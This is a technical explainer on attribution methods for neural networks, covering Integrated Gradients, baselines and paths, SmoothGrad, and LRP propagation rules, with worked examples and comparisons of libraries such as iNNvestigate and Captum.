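# Explanation methods and toolkits for neural networks: Integrated Gradients, LRP, RISE, TCAV and the libraries that implement them

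## What does it mean to explain a network's output, and what access does that take?

Explanation methods for neural networks are procedures for finding out why a trained network gave a particular output. Most assign a number to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a film review, for how much it contributed to the output. Others measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that a person supplies, such as "striped". Researchers published the best-known methods between 2015 and 2018, mostly for image classifiers, and many are now available in software libraries. Developers use the results to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led to a recommendation.

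The word "explain" can mislead, and Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) deliberately avoid it in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*. They speak only of "analyzing" a network and leave interpretation to the user. Alber (2019) concedes that the aims of explanation algorithms can be ambiguous but argues that specific insights are still useful. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, try to distinguish the terms more clearly. They use "interpretability" for a property of the model itself, namely how far a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure. "Explanation" is their broad category, which also includes rules and examples, and "attribution" is the narrower task of dividing one prediction among the input features.

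They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal fact about the world. Suppose a patient's postcode gets a large attribution in a model that predicts illness. The attribution describes the model's calculation, and moving house may not improve the patient's health.

### Layers, scores and gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. In symbols, unit j computes z_j = Σ w_ji·x_i + b_j and outputs g(z_j), which is called its activation. A common choice for g is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. The explanation methods covered here are post hoc, a term that *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph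 Molnar's online textbook, uses for methods applied after training.

The forward pass runs an input through all the layers. A classifier ends with one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It matters which of these is explained, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. With two classes at logits 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.88. If the second logit drops to −2, that probability rises to about 0.98, although the first class's logit is unchanged. Sarpong and Commey therefore explain the logit in problems with several classes, but not every method's inventors made the same choice.

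The backward pass runs from the output to the inputs and computes gradients. A gradient is how fast the output changes when an input or internal value changes very slightly. For a single step from unit i to unit j, the gradient is the weight times the slope of unit j's function, w_ji·g′(z_j). These factors multiply along a longer route through the network, and the products for all routes from an input to the output are added together. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for all the inputs at once. Training uses the same procedure, so every common software framework includes it. ReLU has a slope of 1 when its total is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a unit with a negative total multiplies every route through it by zero.

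### Attributions, baselines and concepts

An attribution is a number given to one input feature for its contribution to one output of the network. The attributions of all the features, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is usually shown as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features that increase the chosen output and blue marks features that suppress it.

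Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. A pixel cannot be missing from an image, so something has to replace it. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

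The choice of baseline changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, x1·x2, at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the two inputs play identical roles, so an even split of ½ each is natural. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so it gets all the credit. In both cases the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness that several methods guarantee.

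Some questions about a network are hard to answer in terms of pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine attribution maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. The maps do not show how important ears are to how the network classifies cats in general, because each is a local explanation, an explanation of one output. A global explanation covers behaviour over a whole class or dataset. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, instead call an explanation of one class "semi-local" and reserve "global" for the model's complete decision logic.

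Kim and colleagues use concepts for questions like the one about ears, where a concept is whatever a set of example inputs has in common. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things, plus random pictures for contrast, and looks for a direction in one layer's activations that separates the two sets. That direction is the concept activation vector (CAV). The concept need not be one of the network's class labels or a category in its training data.

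### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed very slightly. Contribution is how much the feature's presence added to the output, compared with a baseline. The two are easy to confuse, and Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example about money.

A model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the investor can decide from the gradient alone to put a spare dollar into the second. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't add up to the total.) The prediction is almost ten times as sensitive to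 the second investment as to the first, but the first contributes about ten times as much to the total.

In a linear model like this one, multiplying the gradient by the amount invested gives the contribution. Ancona and colleagues write that the two tasks "converge" only when the model is linear. The two numbers still differ in that case, but this multiplication converts one into the other. In a network with ReLUs or other nonlinearities, the gradient at one point no longer determines the contribution, and most of the ingenuity in attribution methods goes into handling this problem.

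Sensitivity is useful to someone who wants to change the output. Attackers, for instance, use gradients to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause large errors. Plain gradient maps show sensitivity to each pixel, while TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), by Kim and colleagues, measures sensitivity to a concept. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) aim to measure contribution.

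The terms "local" and "global" can confuse readers of the original literature. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", and the *Neuron Attribution* documentation page for Captum, a PyTorch library, uses the same labels. These labels are unrelated to the difference between explaining one output and explaining a whole class.

### Four levels of access

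The explanations a person can compute depend on how much of the model they can access. Someone who queries a company's model over the internet may see only its answers, while the company's engineers can read every weight.

| Access | What the user must be able to do | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and read the scores | RISE |
| Gradients | Compute the output's gradient at any chosen input | Integrated Gradients |
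| Structure of every layer | Read each layer's weights and activations, and apply a suitable rule to each type of layer | LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Activations plus example data | Read one layer's activations, take gradients with respect to them, and supply sets of examples | TCAV |

Access to outputs alone is black-box access, and the other three are forms of white-box access. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) presents a method designed for the black-box case. It repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the probability that the model assigns to the class of interest. This makes it a perturbation method, one that alters the input and measures the effect on the output. Ancona and colleagues note that perturbation methods slow down as the number of features grows, in one case taking hours for a single image.

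Gradient access is a modest requirement. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs 20 to 300 gradient calls for one explanation and no change to the network. The user doesn't need to know how the layers are built, because the gradient depends only on the function that the network computes. LRP and DeepLIFT do depend on the layers. They pass credit backward from each layer to the one before it, so a new kind of layer needs its own rule. When Alber and colleagues compared several methods across a range of image networks, they had to leave blanks where a method did not yet support an architecture.

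TCAV is hard to rank against the other methods by access. It needs only one layer's activations and the gradients there, which is less than LRP needs, but it also needs example data for each concept, which access to the model can't provide. In some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. TCAV doesn't require retraining the model.

Integrated Gradients, RISE and TCAV are methods, each of which defines a quantity and a way to compute it. DeepExplain and iNNvestigate, often mentioned alongside them, are libraries, and both include Integrated Gradients. Wenink, on a personal website, describes DeepExplain as a Python package for TensorFlow and Keras that contains both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. A user of iNNvestigate passes it a Keras network and the name of the method to run, so "We explained it with iNNvestigate" leaves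 out which method was used.

These methods depend on the type of model to different degrees, though they are often all called "model-specific". The documentation of *innsight*, a counterpart to iNNvestigate for the R programming language, uses that label for the attribution methods it offers. In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, a model-specific tool works only for a limited class of models, and a model-agnostic tool has no access to internals such as weights. By that definition RISE is model-agnostic, and the model-specific label fits LRP best. Integrated Gradients falls in between, since it works on any differentiable model, meaning one whose output has a usable slope almost everywhere. That covers practically all neural networks and some other models. Sarpong and Commey call gradient methods model-specific, with the qualification that they work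 on any differentiable model. Libraries add their own restrictions. For example, iNNvestigate accepted only Keras models when it came out, though the mathematics of Integrated Gradients doesn't require Keras.

### A network with three inputs

A very small network is enough to show why contribution is hard to measure:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The task is to explain the network's output at (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues drew this network with two inputs. The third, x3, is an addition with a weight of zero, useful for checking whether a method credits an input that has no effect. At (1, 1, 1) the total inside the ReLU is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the network's output is 1. At the baseline the total is 1 and the network's output is 0. The explanation must account for this difference of 1. Changing either x1 or x2 alone from 0 to 1 produces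 the full difference, while changing x3 has no effect.

The plain gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 0). Its x1 component is the product of a factor of −1 going into the ReLU, the ReLU's slope, and another −1 coming out. The ReLU's input is negative, so its slope is 0 and the product is 0. The same holds for x2, and x3 has no path to the output.

The zero gradients correctly describe sensitivity, since reducing x1 to 0.99 leaves the output at exactly 1. But they are useless as a measure of contribution, because they treat x1 and x2 the same as an input that does nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input values, which worked for the investments, gives zeros again. Researchers call this saturation. The features have raised the output to a plateau, where small changes to the input no longer affect it.

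Removing one input at a time does no better. With x1 set to 0 the output is still 1, because x2 is enough by itself, and the same happens with x2 set to 0 because x1 is enough. This redundancy is a separate problem from the flat gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2. The gradient there is also zero, but setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so removal detects the input's effect.

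A good explanation should give x3 an attribution of 0. If the attributions must also add up to 1, and x1 and x2 must get equal treatment because they play equal roles, the answer is (½, ½, 0). That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it would be wrong to read ½ as "without x1 the output would drop by half." An answer of (0, 0, 0) correctly shows that removing any one input leaves the output unchanged. One could also argue for (1, 1, 0), since either x1 or x2 is sufficient, but the attributions would then add up to 2 instead of 1.

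The plain description is "x1 or x2 is enough", but a list with one number per input cannot express "or". Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the attribution methods they compare, the attributions match the effect of removing every group of features only if the model behaves linearly. In the three-input network, removing x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, so each would need an attribution of 0. Removing both changes the output by 1, so the same two attributions would also need to add up to 1.

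## How does Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among the inputs?

The plain gradient gave zeros for the three-input network because the output had already levelled off at (1, 1, 1). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input, including the part where the output was still rising.

Large networks level off in the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as they brightened an image from black to its original form. The score of the correct class rose while the image was still dark and then barely changed, so the gradient at the original image misses most of what produced the score.

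### Distance times average slope

Let x be the input, x′ the baseline and α a number that runs from 0 to 1. The point x′ + α(x − x′) then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along it. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the formula gives the same contributions as in the investment example.

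For the three-input network and the baseline (0, 0, 0), all three inputs equal α along the line, and the total inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α. In the first half of the line, this total is positive and the gradients for x1 and x2 are both 1. In the second half, the ReLU outputs 0 and both gradients are 0. Each of these gradients therefore averages ½, while the gradient for x3 is 0 throughout. Each input changes by 1, so multiplying the average gradients by these changes gives attributions of (½, ½, 0).

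These add up to 1, the full change in the output, and a short proof shows that this always happens. Call the output along the line g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This equality is called completeness, and it holds for any baseline x′.

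A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each. With five steps, the points for the three-input network are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient for x1 is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so x1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, and so does x2. Together they get 0.8, 0.2 short of the true change. With 25 steps, x1 and x2 each get 0.48, and the gap shrinks to 0.04.

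The user can check the calculation by computing f(x) − f(x′) directly and comparing it with the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend doing this and adding steps if the gap is large. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Libraries such as Captum can return the gap as an error estimate. The check covers only the total, so errors in individual attributions can cancel out unnoticed. It also can't reveal a badly chosen baseline.

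The proof assumes that the gradient exists at almost every point on the line, which is nearly always true of ReLU networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception: f = max(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Here x1 and x2 are equal all along the line, and f has no gradient where they are equal, so the integral is undefined. If they differ slightly at the input, the integral is defined, but a small change can move all the credit from x2, as at (1, 1.001), to x1, as at (1.001, 1).

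### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues had a reason for arguing from principles. They found that every experimental test they could think of mixed up three possible culprits: a bad attribution method, a badly behaved network, and unnatural images created by the test itself. So they listed properties that any good method should have, called axioms. Besides completeness, these are:

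- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. (The original paper calls this Sensitivity(b).)
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently they are built.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
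- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms. Plain gradients fail sensitivity because of saturation, and LRP and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance for reasons covered in the next section.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies all the axioms. A path method accumulates gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, straight or not. They argued first that only path methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. For the first step, they relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants. The formula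 of Integrated Gradients had been known in that field since 1974 as the Aumann–Shapley method.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the first step is false as stated. The economic theorem assumes that costs never fall when a participant demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so an attribution method has to allow negative values, and allowing them admits methods that the theorem excluded.

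Paths that double back can give an input an attribution with the wrong sign. Take f = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the straight line gives ½ to each input. Suppose the path first goes once around the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then follows the straight line. The loop adds −1 to x1's attribution, because x1 falls from 1 to 0 while x2 is 1. It adds +1 to x2's, because x2 rises from 0 to 1 while x1 is 1. The final attributions are −½ for x1 and 1½ for x2. They still sum to 1, and the method still satisfies the four axioms, but x1's attribution is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

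Lundstrom and colleagues fix the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

The second step also needed a correction, because other single paths satisfy every axiom on the list, though none is as simple as a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas (2021) with pointing this out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out these other paths by also requiring that attributions stay the same when the units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They also derive Integrated Gradients from several other sets of axioms.

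Averaging over many paths gives an alternative to Integrated Gradients, as the original paper conceded. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect. For f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller value along the whole straight line from baseline to input. Shapley–Shubik gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, and their main objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation, since the number of orders grows very quickly as features are added. The uniqueness result therefore shows only that someone who accepts a particular list of axioms and wants a single path will end up with Integrated Gradients.

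*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that on a smooth model, any method satisfying the completeness, dummy and linearity axioms equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. The paper concludes that these axioms are too restrictive because they push different methods toward similar answers. However, the bound is loose, because it grows with the number of features and a ReLU concentrates all its curvature in one kink. In the three-input network, the gradient at the input times the distance from the baseline gives (0, 0, 0), far from (½, ½, 0).

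Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They start with functions that are 1 inside a box-shaped region of inputs and 0 outside, and choose the attributions for each one. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous function, so linearity extends the choice to a whole network. Different choices produce several existing methods. With one natural choice, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range from 0 to 1.

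For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), that rule gives (1, 1, 5/6). The first two scores are defensible, since x1 or x2 alone is enough for an output of 1. But x3 has no effect on the output and still gets 5/6, the network's average output. Giving up the dummy axiom is therefore a real drawback for anyone who wants to know which inputs don't affect the output.

### Choosing the baseline

With (0, 1, 0) as the baseline instead of (0, 0, 0), all three attributions for the three-input network are zero. The ReLU is off along the whole line, and x2 doesn't change. This result is correct because the output is 1 at both ends, so there is no change to divide. The attributions now measure what x1 and x3 added when x2 was already present, which is nothing. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that an explicit baseline makes clear which question is being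 asked.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole prediction. The baseline should also contain no signal. For example, an attacker can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, and Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may give cleaner edges.

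A serious drawback of a black baseline is that black pixels always get zero attribution, whatever the network does with them, because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a picture of a killer whale, whose black parts get no attribution. Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. A baseline of zero can be even worse for data other than images. In a health model, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent "not measured", and a patient who really had that level would get zero attribution for it.

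They compare several replacements, each with its own flaw:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input, pixel by pixel | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Favours fine detail, since smooth areas hardly change |
| Random noise | Leaves gaps wherever the noise happens to match the picture |

Averaging over many baselines fills these gaps. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training data as the source of baselines and call the result Expected Gradients:

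EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Here E means an average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Computing a full integral for each baseline would be slow, so each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line from that baseline to the input. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the data. Suppose x1 and x2 in the three-input network are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A quarter of the baselines have both at 0 and give ½ to each of them, and the rest give zeros. The averaged attributions are (⅛, ⅛, 0), which sum to ¼, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of ¾.

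Erion and colleagues wanted Expected Gradients to be fast enough to use during training, where a penalty on the attributions can push a network toward smoother attribution maps, for example. One sample per training example was enough for that. In their tests on synthetic data, Expected Gradients beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where plain gradients got 0.10. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

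Some fields have a more natural idea of absence. For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using a generative model to picture the same patient without the disease. If the two pictures differed only in the diseased areas, only those areas could get a nonzero attribution, and the paper calls such a map perfect. But the factor x_i − x′_i guarantees this result whatever the network has learned, because it is zero wherever the pictures match. Even if the network had learned to recognise a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, the stamp would get zero attribution because it is in both pictures. This baseline suits a doctor who asks which part of the disease raised the score, but it could mislead a developer looking for shortcuts.

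A baseline can also be statistically typical but unrealistic. The average of many weather states may be a state that never occurs, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that such a baseline can be a problem for a model trained only on real states. Some researchers use two baselines. For example, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains an EEG-based depression detector using both a flat zero signal and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data.

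### Choosing the path

The attributions depend on the path as well as the starting point. If x1 in the three-input network moves from 0 to 1 before x2 does, x1 gets all the credit and the attributions are (1, 0, 0). If x2 moves first, they are (0, 1, 0), which also satisfies completeness.

The usual complaint about the straight-line path is that it produces speckled maps for images. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the speckle to the path. The gradient's magnitude is typically at least ten times the slope of the output along the path, so most of the gradient points toward changes that have little to do with the picture. These parts don't cancel over the whole line because gradients at different points are correlated, so irrelevant pixels accumulate attributions.

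Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, uses the network's gradients to choose the route. At each step it considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients. It delays moving pixels with large gradients because those gradients may shrink in the meantime. In the three-input network, x3 would move first, since its gradient is 0. Then x1 and x2 would tie and move together, which again gives (½, ½, 0).

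The route can move far from the straight line and pass through images unlike any in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues add anchors, points on the straight line that the route must pass through. Completeness still holds, but the method is slower for a single image because each step depends on the one before, whereas a computer can process all the points on a straight line at once.

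Other researchers use different paths. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add the image's broad structure first and its fine texture later. They prove that this order is optimal for reconstructing the image, but say that this doesn't make the attributions more faithful. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) questions the use of single blended images and instead follows the network's average response over a range of possible inputs as information about each feature gradually appears.

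### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with noisy maps without changing the path or the baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradient for a single pixel can swing widely between two pictures that look identical to a person. So they add random noise to the picture, compute a map, repeat this n times, and average the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

M can be any gradient-based map, including a plain gradient map or an Integrated Gradients map, so SmoothGrad is a wrapper around other methods. Each ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that results changed little beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples and 100 Integrated Gradients steps per sample, one map takes 5,000 gradient evaluations.

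Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input reduces noise but does not fix saturation. In the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never brings x1 + x2 below 1, so the averaged gradient for x1 is about 0.0002. This is as useless for measuring x1's contribution as the original gradient of zero.

The original evidence was a visual inspection of 200 images, in which Smilkov and colleagues found the maps more coherent. They acknowledge that the speckle might accurately show how the network decides, in which case removing it would make the map easier to read but less accurate. With many samples, the average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, so the map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts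 the chance of this at up to about 12.6% with the usual setting and argues that these out-of-range values add noise of their own.

### How much do these choices change the map?

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested several combinations on photographs from ImageNet and Open Images and on retinal scans from people screened for diabetic eye disease. They scored each map by how well it separated the regions human annotators had marked from the rest of the picture. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested an edge detector, which finds outlines in the picture without using the network.

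| Method and baseline | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Integrated Gradients, average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Integrated Gradients, average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Guided, no anchors, black | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors, black | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
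| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, black | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |

On the photographs, the baseline mattered less than the path, and SmoothGrad mattered most. The order was very different on the retinal scans, where SmoothGrad and the guided path without anchors both did slightly worse than the edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps may be better for this task, and smoothing makes maps less sparse. A setting tuned on pictures of dogs and birds may therefore be a poor choice for a medical model.

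The scores measure how well the maps agree with people's markings, not with the network's calculation. An accurate map of a network that recognises boats by the water around them should therefore score low. Even so, ordinary Integrated Gradients did disappointingly on Open Images, scoring below an edge detector with all three baselines. Baselines with similar average scores can also produce very different maps of the same image. The whale's black skin gets exactly zero attribution with a black baseline but can get a large attribution with a white one. The choice of baseline also affects some tests of faithfulness, as a later section explains.

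### What the method needs

The model must be differentiable. This rules out decision trees because their output is flat between sudden jumps, so every feature would get zero. Each explanation also needs a meaningful baseline and tens to hundreds of gradient evaluations. DeepLIFT is a faster approximation that uses a single backward pass.

Text needs an extra step because there is no word halfway between "good" and "morning". A language network first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can vary smoothly, so the path runs through the embedding values. The method gives each number in the embedding an attribution, and their sum is the token's attribution.

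For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. For an English–German translation network, they set every embedding in the baseline to zero except those for the start and end markers, then computed attributions for each German word separately. "Morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning", and "und" to "and".

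## How do LRP and DeepLIFT pass credit back through the layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from the output, divide the credit for it among the units in the layer below, and repeat this for each layer until the credit reaches the inputs. This takes only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs many gradient evaluations.

### Dividing the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this credit relevance. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own score. In a classifier this is normally the logit. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for example, removes any final softmax before starting. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed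 to its total. With z_j = Σ w_ji·x_i + b_j as before, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j) · R_j

where the sum runs over all the units j that unit i feeds.

When the three-input network's input is (0.2, 0.3, 1), the total inside the ReLU is 0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The output unit therefore starts with a relevance of 0.5. Its total is made up of 1 from its bias and −0.5 from the ReLU, so its bias gets (1/0.5) × 0.5 = 1 and the ReLU gets −0.5. One layer down, the ReLU's total is made up of 1 from its bias, −0.2 from x1 and −0.3 from x2. So x1 gets (−0.2/0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.2, x2 gets 0.3, x3 gets 0 and the ReLU's bias gets −1.

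Relevance that reaches a bias stops there, because a bias has no inputs. At (0.2, 0.3, 1) the two biases happen to cancel, so the attributions sum to the output. But at (1, 1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so the output unit's bias receives the whole score of 1. All three inputs get zero, as they did with the plain gradient.

Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can go to the unit's inputs instead. Splitting each bias's share evenly among its unit's inputs at (1, 1, 1) gives attributions of (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). These now sum to 1, but x3 gets −⅓ even though it contributes nothing to the output.

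Negative relevance is evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues explained a network's score for "6" on an image of a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit had positive relevance because it resembles a 6, and the arc at the top had negative relevance because a 6 doesn't have one.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

Dividing by z_j causes trouble when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If a unit's inputs contribute 100 and −99.9, the basic rule multiplies its relevance by 1,000 for one and by −999 for the other. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

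R_i = Σ_j w_ji·x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The ε term absorbs some relevance, much as a bias does. In a ReLU network, exploding relevance is less of a risk than it seems, because a unit with a total near zero also has very little relevance to pass on. There, ε mainly damps weakly active units.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(w, 0). A tutorial from TU Berlin writes the basic, epsilon and gamma rules as special cases of one formula. The alpha-beta rule separates the positive and negative contributions completely:

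R_i = Σ_j (α·p_ji/P_j − β·n_ji/N_j) · R_j

Here p_ji is the size of input i's contribution if it is positive, and n_ji is its size if it is negative. P_j and N_j are the corresponding totals for unit j, including its bias. Setting α − β = 1 keeps the total relevance constant, apart from what the biases absorb. Bach and colleagues originally used a plus sign before β and set α + β = 1, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) still does. The setting α = 2, β = 1 in most papers is α = 2, β = −1 in that convention.

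Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 6 and −2.

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing −2 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, often called the z⁺ rule.

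These differences compound over many layers, so "we used LRP" does not fully describe a method. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), by several of LRP's inventors, says that users typically choose α and ε to give heatmaps "the desired quality". It reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one image network, CaffeNet, but gave maps that were too sparse on another, GoogleNet. *EVO-LRP* (2025) instead searches for settings automatically, using numerical scores for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness.

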